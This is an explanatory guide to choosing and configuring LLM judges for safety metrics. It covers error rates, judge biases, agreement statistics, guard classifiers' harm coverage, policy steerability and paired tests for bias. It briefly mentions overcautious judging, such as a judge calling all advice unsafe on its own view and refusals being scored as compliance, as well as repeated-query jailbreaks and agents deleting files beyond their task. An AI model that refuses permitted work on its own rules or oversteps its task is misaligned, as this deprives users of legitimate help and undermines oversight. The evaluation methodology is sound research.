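# Choosing an LLM judge for a specific failure mode and fixing its reasoning level

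## What does an LLM judge do, and how do its errors enter a safety metric?

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or classifies another model's output against stated criteria. AI developers and researchers use judges to produce safety metrics, such as the share of answers that give usable help with a crime, or the share of runs in which a coding agent deletes files outside its task. Each metric measures how often one failure mode, a defined kind of bad output or action, occurs. According to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025), most researchers rely on automated classifiers because human evaluation is expensive. Some of these classifiers are general-purpose models working from a prompt, and others are guard classifiers, which are fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a set list of harms.

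### From one output to a metric

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) collected GPT-4o-mini's responses to test prompts, such as a request to estimate somebody's credit score. The model often replied with a one-sentence prediction and no disclaimer. The researchers put the prompt and response into a second prompt for the judge, together with a rubric, the written criteria and scale that the judge has to apply. Their rubric has six yes/no questions, such as whether the response refuses, is safe or gives warnings, and requires a one-line explanation for each answer. The judge generates its verdict as text. In a set-up like this, a short program called the parser extracts the yes or no from the text and stores it as a label, 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The mean of the labels over the test set is the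 measured failure rate.

That mean doesn't show the verdicts on individual outputs. In one case, a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated an English answer safe even though it lacked warnings, but rated the Hindi translation of the same answer unsafe because it lacked warnings.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes yes/no rubrics from pairwise comparison, where the judge picks the better of two outputs, and from direct assessment, where it grades one output on a numeric scale. A failure rate needs a yes or no for each output, but much of the research on judges' weaknesses used pairwise comparison, so not all of its findings carry over to yes/no judging.

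The judge configuration is everything that determines a verdict: the model version, the reasoning level, the prompt, the rubric, the sampling settings (which control randomness in the generated text), the token limit on the length of a reply, and the parser. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning level sets how much. OpenAI calls this setting reasoning effort and offers values from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Defaults also differ by model, so a judge has a reasoning level even if nobody chose one. For example, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes in the documentation of its evaluation software that Grok 4.5 defaults to high effort and that users cannot switch its reasoning off. A reasoning model can also use up its token limit before it produces any visible answer, which leaves the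 parser with no verdict to read.

A short model name can be a pointer to another model, so an evaluator who uses one may get a different judge next month without changing any code. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model named gpt-5.6-sol, and a forum post, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's explanation from 2023 that the generic name gpt-4 pointed to the latest version. OpenAI's list of model names also includes snapshots, which are dated versions that don't change, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 beside plain gpt-4o.

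### How the judge's errors become part of the number

A judge can miss a real failure or flag an acceptable output. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of real failures that it flags. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Prevalence, which the metric is supposed to estimate, is the true share of outputs that show the failure.

Suppose the test set has N outputs. Then N × prevalence of them are real failures, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of those. The remaining N × (1 − prevalence) are acceptable, and the judge flags a fraction FPR of those. Add the two groups of flagged outputs, divide by N, and the result is what the metric reports on average:

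measured rate = TPR × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the classical misclassification relationship. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equation for judges that mark answers as correct, so a "positive" there is a correct answer, not a failure.

Take a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01, which sounds respectable, and a failure with a prevalence of 2%. In 10,000 outputs there are 200 failures, of which the judge flags 180. There are also 9,800 acceptable outputs, of which it flags 98. The metric reports 278 in 10,000, or 2.78%, and about a third of the flagged outputs are false alarms. The same judge does very different things to the number at other prevalences:

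| Prevalence | From real failures | From false alarms | Measured rate | False alarms as share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.00% | 0.90% | 9.90% | 9% |
| 2% | 1.80% | 0.98% | 2.78% | 35% |
| 1% | 0.90% | 0.99% | 1.89% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1.00% | 1.09% | 92% |

At a prevalence of about 1%, false alarms are as common as real failures, and at lower prevalence they outnumber them. A model with no failures would still have a measured failure rate of 1%. For this judge, the measured rate is too high when the prevalence is under about 9% and too low when it is above that. Lee and colleagues give a general formula for this threshold, which in the terms used here is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

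The formula also shows that when failures are rare, the metric is much more sensitive to the FPR than to the TPR. At 2% prevalence, a rise of one percentage point in the FPR adds 0.98 points to the measured rate, while a fall of one point in the TPR subtracts only 0.02. If a change to the judge moves its FPR from 0.01 to 0.02, the metric rises from 2.78% to 3.76% even though the tested model hasn't changed. False positives also make real improvements look smaller. With the FPR at 0.01, if developers halve the true rate from 2% to 1%, the measured rate falls by only about a third.

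A judge's FPR can be well above 0.01. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 had a TPR of 0.871 and an FPR of 0.032 on a non-safety task, deciding whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper were similar. With those rates, a failure that occurs in 2% of cases would be measured at roughly 4.9%. Judges can err just as badly in the other direction, by missing failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in production that monitors agents carrying out transactions for customers and has a recall of only about 0.2. With a TPR that low, a reading near zero is almost no evidence of how often failures occur. Evaluators can correct the metric by solving the formula for the prevalence, but only if they have measured both rates.

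False alarms also accumulate when a test allows repeated attempts. Some jailbreak attacks, which try to get a model past its safety training, query the model repeatedly until the judge labels a response a success. Beyer and colleagues point out that each extra query is another chance for a false positive. With an FPR of 0.01 and independent errors, a hundred attempts against a model that never fails would produce at least one false success 63% of the time. Errors on similar outputs are probably not independent, so the real figure may well be lower, but the single-attempt FPR is still the wrong one to quote for such an attack.

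### Two senses of "bias"

A judge's TPR and FPR vary, although the worked example treats them as constants. This variation is related to bias, a word with two meanings in this field.

"Bias" can refer to a failure mode in the text being evaluated. For example, a hiring assistant shows bias if it rates the same CV lower under a different name, and a metric may be designed to catch this.

In the other sense, the judge itself is biased, meaning that its verdicts depend on something irrelevant to the rubric. Its TPR or FPR in the formula then changes with the order of the answers, their length, an apologetic tone, or the model that wrote them. A judge could be excellent at spotting an unfair hiring recommendation and still be too lenient on text from its own model family.

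The most dramatic case is position bias, where a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare pairs of answers in both orders, and the verdict changed with the order in 55.4% of pairs. The size of the bias varies widely between judges. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from one half. The difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Position bias is mainly a concern for pairwise metrics, because a metric that judges outputs one at a time has no answer order to swap.

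Answer length has little effect on verdicts. Norman and colleagues found correlations between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 judges. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) lengthened answers in safety comparisons without changing their meaning, and win rates moved by less than 2.5%. Apologies had a much larger effect. When they added an apology to the start of an otherwise unchanged answer and asked which version was safer, GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic one almost every time. The effect shrank to around 15 points or less when the two answers came from different models. All their judges date from 2024 or before, so the exact sizes may not hold for current ones, but an answer that apologises and then complies is an obvious case to try on any judge.

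The evidence is mixed on whether judges favour answers from their own model family. Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on answers from the same family, so that better answers would not be mistaken for favouritism. Each of the four families got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. Pombal and colleagues found a preference even under rubrics that a program can check, such as whether code passes a given test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and that hiding the name of the answering model made very little difference. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human scores and detected no family preference in any of three model families. The effect seems to depend on the models and the task, and using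 a judge from outside the tested model's family is a simple precaution.

Suppose a judge's leniency toward one developer's model cuts its TPR on that model's outputs from 0.90 to 0.80. At 2% prevalence, the measured failure rate falls from 2.78% to 2.58%, a drop few people would notice. If the leniency also halves the FPR, because the judge passes more borderline outputs, the measured rate falls to 2.09%, about a quarter lower than that of a rival model with the same true rate. Similar differences between judges occur in practice. Beyer and colleagues applied two widely used safety judges to more than five million outputs, and the resulting attack success rates differed by up to 24% depending on which model had produced the outputs, and by up to 25% for specific attacks.

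### Why raw agreement misleads

Evaluators commonly check a judge by comparing its labels with those of people or other judges and reporting the percentage that match. This percentage is nearly useless for rare failures. At 2% prevalence, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect human rater on 98% of outputs, even though its TPR is zero.

Chance-corrected agreement is agreement beyond what the raters' label frequencies alone would produce. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Krippendorff's alpha makes the same sort of correction, starting from disagreements, and can handle more than two raters. Both equal 1 for perfect agreement and come out around 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here are three invented sets of 100 outputs, each labelled by judges A and B:

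| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both label it acceptable | 98 | 97 | 49 |
| Both flag it | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| Only A flags it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B flags it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.005 | 0.49 | 0.96 |

In the first set, each judge flags one output in a hundred. Two judges labeling at random at those rates would agree on 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 98.02% of outputs, slightly more than the real pair did. Chance agreement is this high because almost every label is the same. The second set differs by a single output that both judges flag, and alpha rises to 0.49.

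In one real example, Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judges whether answers to advice requests, translated into Telugu, were refusals. Raw agreement was 99.19%, but alpha was only 0.05. They take the low alpha as a sign that the high raw agreement was never evidence of reliability. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents, attributes most of its near-zero and negative kappas to the rarity of violations, not to arbitrary guessing by the judges. *AdversaBench* (2026) also warns that kappa can collapse even when judges agree on the hard cases. These readings are compatible, because two or three flagged outputs are too few to show whether the judges recognise the failure. The earlier jump from −0.005 to 0.49 shows how much a small change can move the coefficient.

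This is why Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both figures. When their judges assessed whether the English advice was safe, raw agreement was 74% and alpha was −0.04. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe and the other judges did not, so rarity does not explain the low alpha. A metric built on these verdicts would have shown a serious problem or hardly any, depending on the judge.

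Anyone setting up a safety metric has to choose a judge and decide which settings to fix it at. A judge's TPR and FPR depend on the failure mode and the kind of text, so a good record on violent content is weak evidence that it will judge financial advice well. Fixing the settings, including the reasoning level, helps ensure that a change in the measured rate does not come from a change in the judge. A judge with fixed settings can still be wrong. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and the two with the strongest position bias, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on every rerun.

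## Which judges can be trusted to spot harmful content?

Evaluators count harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime or encouragement of self-harm, with guard classifiers, general models given a rubric, or policy-reading classifiers. Common guards include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Allen AI's WildGuard. Policy-reading classifiers, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, combine the other two approaches. Developers train them specifically to label content, but the user supplies the written policy at run time.

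### What a guard classifier's list leaves out

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, a traditional classifier learns from labelled examples and infers the safety policy from what the unsafe ones have in common, without ever being given the policy itself. If the examples contain no fraud, the classifier is unlikely to flag fraud, and a developer who wants it to do so has to retrain it.

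Guard models differ a lot in the harms they cover. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compares three of them. Llama Guard 3 follows the hazard taxonomy of MLCommons, an industry consortium. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. WildGuard covers privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses.

The researchers put 346 harmful questions to five open-weight models. They asked each question four times: with no reference material, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with related articles that didn't, and with random ones. Then they ran all three guards on the nearly 7,000 answers. Here is the share that each guard flagged, for some of the harms:

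| Type of harm | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Financial crimes | 17.2% | 0.8% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| Assault and battery | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| All 20 types | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

On fraud, ShieldGemma flagged about 1 in 400 answers, while each of the other two guards flagged around 60 in 400, even though the three look roughly interchangeable in the bottom row. A fraud metric built on ShieldGemma would be close to zero for almost any model.

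These are flag rates rather than true positive rates, because the data had no human labels for harm. ShieldGemma's 33% on chemical weapons could reflect good detection or over-flagging. Its 0.2% on fraud seems too low, since two guards with different training lists each flagged about 15%.

ShieldGemma gives a probability for each of four policies, and the researchers called an answer unsafe if any of them passed 0.5. The evaluator chooses this threshold, and a lower one catches more harmful answers but also flags more acceptable ones. The threshold and the resulting TPR and FPR make up the judge's operating point. Probably no threshold would fix the fraud figure, since none of the four policies mentions fraud.

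Voting doesn't close the gap either. Indira Saravanan and Fraser count an answer as unsafe when at least two of the three guards flag it. ShieldGemma almost never flags fraud, so both of the other guards have to agree. The vote flagged 13.0% of the fraud answers, fewer than either Llama Guard or WildGuard did alone. Among the answers that supplied the harmful information but escaped the vote, the researchers found many about non-violent crimes or historical events that the guards probably should have flagged. In others, the model had added that the information was for educational purposes only.

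### Classifiers that read the policy at run time

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two open-weight models, 120b and 20b, trained to label content by reasoning from a policy the evaluator supplies. To make the models check for fraud, the evaluator can add a paragraph on fraud to the policy. The models output their reasoning along with the final label, so the evaluator can read which clause of the policy they relied on.

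OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* says users can set the reasoning level to low, medium or high with the reasoning_effort parameter in the system message. The default is medium. OpenAI's model card, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, suggests adjusting the level to the use case and to how fast the answer has to be. Adjusting the level suits live moderation better than a metric that people compare from month to month.

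A test by Lim, Choi and Kim, who work for a South Korean AI safety company, includes all three kinds of judge and has human labels. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim and colleagues (2026) used 520 question-and-answer pairs about financial harms, such as market manipulation and help with money laundering. They gave each judge the same pairs under three rubrics. One, in the style of the HarmBench benchmark, asks whether the answer carries out a specific harmful behaviour. Another, modelled on ShieldGemma's prompt, asks whether it violates a stated policy. The third, written for finance, asks whether it helps an attacker directly or indirectly. These are the accuracies:

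| Judge | Kind | HarmBench style | ShieldGemma style | Finance rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | guard | 75.00% | 59.62% | 84.23% |
| GuardReasoner 3B | guard | 65.19% | 87.31% | 63.65% |
| Gemma 3 12B | general | 91.35% | 85.19% | 85.96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | general | 93.08% | 85.19% | 92.88% |
| gpt-oss-20b | general, reasoning | 90.96% | 92.23% | 92.31% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | policy-reading | 92.69% | 92.23% | 94.62% |
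| 12B judge trained for the study | policy-reading | 94.23% | 94.12% | 94.88% |

The guards did worst, and their accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the rubric. Under the HarmBench-style rubric, Llama Guard missed 27% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the acceptable ones. Under the ShieldGemma-style rubric, it missed only 16% of the harmful answers but wrongly flagged roughly three quarters of the acceptable ones, based on its 59.62% accuracy on a set of 312 harmful and 208 acceptable answers. Llama Guard was trained on its own list of harms, so these results aren't a fair test of what it was built for, but they are a reason for caution about using it with another rubric.

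OpenAI's policy-reading model did well, but so did gpt-oss-20b, the general model that OpenAI built it from. The special training added at most 2.3 points.

Lim and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B first on examples with fixed, human-written rubrics, then on a growing share of examples that each had a separate rubric written by GPT-4.1. With this gradual schedule, the gap between the judge's best and worst accuracy was 0.76 points, or about four answers out of 520, compared with 3.60 points when both kinds of example were mixed from the start. The result comes from one training run and one field, and the judge's developers also designed the test. The test also relies on the assumption that all three rubrics should lead to the same label. Since the rubrics contain different questions, a borderline answer could reasonably pass one and fail another, so a small gap isn't necessarily an error.

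### General models are steadier on violence than on advice

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared overt harm with a subtler kind, using questions from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Of these questions, 300 cover advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and automated decisions about people. They include 50 original questions and five variants of each, with different names, places and currencies. The other 56 cover violence, extremism, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered all 356 in English, and the researchers then used Google Translate to translate the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

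Six judges then applied the six-question rubric, which covers helpfulness, explanations and cultural cues as well as refusals, safety and warnings. If a translation keeps the meaning, the verdict shouldn't change. The researchers therefore measured how well each judge agreed with itself across the six languages. On the Safety criterion they found:

| Judge | Violence: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Advice: raw agreement |
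|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 94.67% | 0.46 | 87.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 97.39% | 0.51 | 98.07% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 93.82% | 0.58 | 80.04% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 95.47% | 0.29 | 98.75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 84.61% | undefined | 100% |
| Command-A | 0.37 | 94.62% | 0.09 | 98.67% |

Every judge with an alpha for both violence and advice was more consistent on violence. Command-A had 98.67% agreement on advice but an alpha of only 0.09, because nearly all its labels were the same. GPT-4o-mini, which was judging its own answers, gave every piece of advice the same verdict in every language, so its perfect agreement is not evidence that it can tell safe advice from unsafe.

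The good figures for violence also need careful interpretation. GPT-4o-mini mostly responded to those questions with refusals or standard disclaimers, so a judge could do well just by recognising refusals. The judges were very consistent on the Refusal criterion in this group, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99, which suggests they can tell a refusal from an answer in all six languages. The study offers little evidence on whether they would be equally consistent on violent text that a model had actually produced.

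Agreement between different judges follows the same pattern. Alpha for the safety of the violence answers ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French, while alpha for advice was slightly below zero in every language. (The French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria, which looks like a copying error.) Part of the disagreement is about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 justified its many unsafe verdicts on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all. That position is defensible, but the other judges didn't share it, so pooling their votes would average two incompatible policies.

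The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write ten paraphrases of each advice answer, varying the tone, the order and the firmness of the conclusion. The judges' self-agreement on safety across the paraphrases ranged from an alpha of 0.08 for Command-A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Not all of the rating changes are mistakes, since a reader could well think a confident hiring verdict is less safe than a tentative one.

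This study measures consistency, not accuracy, because it has no correct labels to compare the judges' verdicts with. The judges are mostly small or older models, so larger current ones may do better. Vishnubhotla and colleagues left the temperature, the setting for randomness, at each model's default. Some of the inconsistency they attribute to language may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

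### Do judges apply a policy that isn't their own?

Writing the policy into the rubric is an obvious remedy for disagreements like the one over advice. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges then follow the policy. They call this steerability and measure it as the share of verdicts that change when the policy changes.

Their 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained for safety classification: Llama Guard 4, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The main test set had 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators marked which of five harm categories each prompt touched on, and whether it did so as neutral information or in a more serious way. From these marks, the researchers could work out the correct label under any policy built from the same categories.

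The standard policy counts only serious content as unsafe. One variant counted all self-harm information as safe and all sexual content as unsafe. A stricter variant counted any mention of a listed category as unsafe, including a request for self-harm support services. The two variants should have changed over 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only 5% on average.

Removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by at most 0.02, probably because the standard policy resembles what the models had already learned in safety training. Good agreement with human labels on a standard benchmark is therefore not evidence that a judge is using the rubric.

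Most of the judges could follow even a deliberately absurd policy. When told that only ball sports are unsafe, they labelled more than 95% of a set of sports texts correctly. Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron did much worse than the other judges, which included gpt-oss-safeguard. On genuinely harmful prompts, all of which count as safe under the sports policy, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small model from Cohere, got 15 to 45% wrong. Errors seem to start when the written policy conflicts with a boundary from safety training.

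If so, taking the word "safety" out of the task should help. Alloula and colleagues kept the criteria but asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead of unsafe or safe, and the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. The extra changes didn't always make the judges more accurate. The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the share of acceptable items that the judge passes. Guessing would score 50%. When the judges rated prompts under the variant on self-harm and sexual content, the neutral labels raised balanced accuracy from 57.5% to 68.1%. When they rated models' answers under the stricter variant, it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%. On two other datasets, neutral labels improved the rating of answers by about 2 to 7 points. Neutral labels are easy to use and worth trying, but only with labelled examples to check the result.

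GPT-5.2 was consistently among the most steerable judges and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability was not reliably related to accuracy, so an evaluator has to test for both.

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) seems to contradict these findings. Its judges read trajectories, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Many of those changes were warranted, because the researchers had deliberately picked many cases where human labels differ between a strict and a lenient reading. Their lenient policy also differs in kind from the variants that Alloula and colleagues used, because it only softens the threshold, for instance from any violation to clear and significant ones. A judge may readily relax its overall strictness but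 still resist treating self-harm content as harmless or neutral information as harmful, though this explanation is a guess because the two studies used different material.

### Rewording the same rubric

A judge's verdicts should change when a policy changes in substance, but not when only its wording does. To test whether wording alone affects verdicts, Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy without changing its meaning, and three annotators had to agree that each rewrite was equivalent. They also ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the disagreement between those runs, so that random variation wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the wording.

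| Judge | Verdicts changed by rewording, beyond rerun noise | Rerun noise |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.1% (not significant) | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Gathering the policy's exceptions into a section at the front was the most disruptive edit for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and it changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts beyond noise. Metadata that should be irrelevant, such as version numbers and review notes, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. The 10.5% was for GPT-5.4-mini, which also gave different verdicts on 6.8% of identical reruns, so much of that figure may be noise. Even so, an evaluator who updates the rubric's version number should check that the failure rate hasn't changed as a result.

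Judges reacted several times more strongly to real policy changes (32% to 71%) than to cosmetic ones (9.1%), although Weng and colleagues conclude that the reactions are comparable in strength. The cosmetic effect is still big enough to matter for a rare failure, where a shift of one or two points can double the measured rate. It also varies with the policy: GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under one base policy and the most affected under another. A stability test's result therefore applies mainly to the rubric tested.

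Lim and colleagues tested how rewording affected the judge they had trained, by swapping in synonyms and by asking about outcomes instead of actions. Accuracy stayed between 94.81% and 95.00%, a difference of one answer in 520. More than one verdict may have changed, because a new error and a new correct verdict cancel out in the accuracy.

### Choosing by type of content

For overt harm, such as violence, weapons or self-harm, a guard classifier is a reasonable starting point if its training list includes that harm. Evaluators should check its flag rate for each harm separately, because the overall rate can hide a category where it flags almost nothing. For fraud or cybercrime, ShieldGemma is a poor choice on current evidence, and a policy-reading classifier or a general model with a rubric is safer. Borderline cases are worth rechecking whichever judge is used. On prompts whose safe examples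 closely resembled unsafe ones, the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested averaged a balanced accuracy of only 67%, even under the standard policy.

Asking a judge only "is this safe?" works worst for regulated advice. The evaluator first has to decide what counts as a failure, for example whether a model must not estimate someone's credit score at all or may do so with a disclaimer. Narrower questions then give more consistent verdicts. In the advice group, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges' agreement with themselves across languages ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 on whether an answer gives an explanation. On whether it gives warnings, the range was 0.66 to 0.83, except for Command-A at 0.39. Agreement between different judges on warnings was still low, with alphas of 0.13 to 0.19, so the rubric should specify what a sufficient warning contains.

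For a custom policy, gpt-oss-safeguard and the more steerable general models are the natural candidates. A quick way to check whether a judge follows the policy is to run it with and without the policy on cases where the policy departs from common practice. If the verdicts barely differ, the judge is applying its own rules. This matters less for an organisation whose policy is close to the big developers' policies, because the judge's built-in boundary will be roughly right.

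For languages other than English, a judge's accuracy in another language is weak evidence of how well it will do. Alloula and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge in Korean but only seventh in Japanese. General command of a language doesn't guarantee accurate judging either. Tiny Aya came first on a test of general knowledge in Korean but last as a judge of Korean prompts. The only dependable way to choose a judge is to test the candidates on a separate sample for each language, labelled by native speakers.

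Slang is easier to deal with. The same study used English prompts built around terms that had appeared or changed meaning after July 2024, such as "LeBron" as a euphemism for masturbation. Adding a short explanation of the term to the judge's prompt raised the average F1 score by 0.06 (F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct). In the four other languages, explaining regional terms did not consistently improve scores, probably because most judges already knew the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm.

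## Which judges can be trusted to spot bias and unequal treatment?

Bias is often harder for a judge to spot than instructions for a crime, which it can usually recognise by reading one answer. This is because an answer that looks acceptable by itself may be worse than the answer another person would have received.

Suppose an employer asks a model to screen applicants for a technician's job. For a 34-year-old, the model writes: "Eight years' experience and a current certificate. Invite to interview." For a 61-year-old with the same CV, it writes: "Eight years' experience and a current certificate. Phone first to discuss the physical demands." The model treats the two applicants unequally by suggesting the call only for the older one. A judge that reads only the answer about the older applicant has little reason to object, since an employer might sensibly phone anyone about the physical demands.

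A single pair could be an accident, because models don't always answer the same prompt in the same way. So the evaluator repeats the test with 200 CVs, each in a younger and an older version, and gets these invented results:

| | Older version invited | Older version not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Younger version invited | 120 | 30 |
| Younger version not invited | 10 | 40 |

The model invites 75% of the younger applicants and 65% of the older ones. Its two decisions differ in 40 pairs: it invites only the younger applicant in 30 of them and only the older one in 10. If age made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would come up by chance only about twice in a thousand tests. A judge reading the 400 answers one by one could easily pass them all.

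Some off-the-shelf bias metrics score answers one at a time. In the Bias test from Openlayer, an AI evaluation platform, a judge scores each output between 0 and 1 for eight kinds of bias, including gender, age and political bias, and the platform averages the scores. This is a reasonable way to catch stereotyped or demeaning wording, which is usually visible in a single output. Catching unequal treatment of groups requires pairs of prompts that differ in one attribute, such as age. Catching political slant also requires pairs, but the two prompts are requests for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay for stricter gun laws and one against them.

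### When decisions can be counted

The hiring example doesn't need a judge, because a parser can record each decision and the metric is the difference between two rates. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues that took this approach, comparing how often a model decided "yes" as the demographic details in the prompt changed.

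*HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026) used counting to measure a related failure, choosing interview questions that break US employment law. Each of 18 models was told to pick 25 questions from a bank of 150 lawful and 50 unlawful ones, and the metric is the unlawful share of its picks. Nine attorneys checked the bank rather than the picks, and agreed with 97.7% of the lawful labels and 86.7% of the unlawful ones. The models differed widely. When the prompt said that the company's insurer required candidates without pre-existing conditions, 41.7% of GPT-4o-mini's picks were unlawful, compared with 0.6% of GPT-5.4's.

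Counting still depends on the parser and on how the evaluator treats odd cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average was 2.47% over all trials but 0.10% over trials where it picked exactly 25 questions. The researchers also scored a refusal as zero unlawful questions, so a model that refuses a lot looks compliant.

A judge may have to extract a model's decision from a free-text explanation, which is easy. Bhargava and colleagues used 697 scenarios in which two candidates have identical qualifications but differ in characteristics such as race, gender or age. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled each answer as equal treatment, favouring the privileged candidate or favouring the marginalised one, and ignored tone and disclaimers. A human annotator who couldn't see the labels agreed on 98.8% of 720 answers, with a kappa of 0.978. GPT-5.6 Sol, as a second judge, did slightly better, at 99.2%.

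This nearly perfect judge could not correct a flaw in the pairs. The main runs always listed the privileged candidate first, and all six tested models favoured whoever was listed first when choosing between identical candidates. When the researchers averaged over both orders, the models leaned towards the marginalised candidate. An evaluator who used only one order could therefore report the opposite of a model's real preference. Running both orders solves this, as does giving each applicant a separate prompt, as in the technician example.

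The rubric also has to account for what the prompt asked. In one hiring scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked who was likely to be picked, and it named the privileged candidate, citing documented discrimination. When asked who should be picked, it chose the other candidate. A judge that flags every difference between candidates would count the prediction as bias, even though the prediction only describes how employers behave.

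### Stereotypes, and whose opinion of them counts

A parser can't decide whether wording is demeaning, so metrics for stereotypes need a judge. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compares judges with people in unusual detail. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one trait of the main character, and they looked for other traits that the model added unusually often. They counted an association between traits a and b only if it was statistically significant and had a lift, P(b given a) / P(b), of at least 2. If a tenth of all characters worked in finance but half of the Jewish characters did, the lift would be 5. Each of those stories could be inoffensive by itself, so some stereotypes appear only when an evaluator compares many outputs.

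The researchers then asked 247 people in the UK and the same 23 models to rate, on a five-point scale, how far each of 1,580 associations reinforced a harmful stereotype. People's and models' average ratings correlated moderately (0.62). Models rated stereotypes about age, religion, income, education, political orientation and immigration status as less harmful than people did, by 0.13 to 0.31 points, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful, by 0.12 points.

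These gaps are small on a five-point scale, but they could still distort a comparison between groups, because a failure rate needs a cutoff. If the evaluator counts everything rated 4 or above, a judge that rates income stereotypes 0.3 points too low will miss borderline stereotypes about poor people while still counting borderline ones about women. An evaluator who wants to compare groups should therefore check the judge against human labels for each group separately. The models in this study rated bare associations, such as "high income" with "Jewish", and might do better or worse on whole stories.

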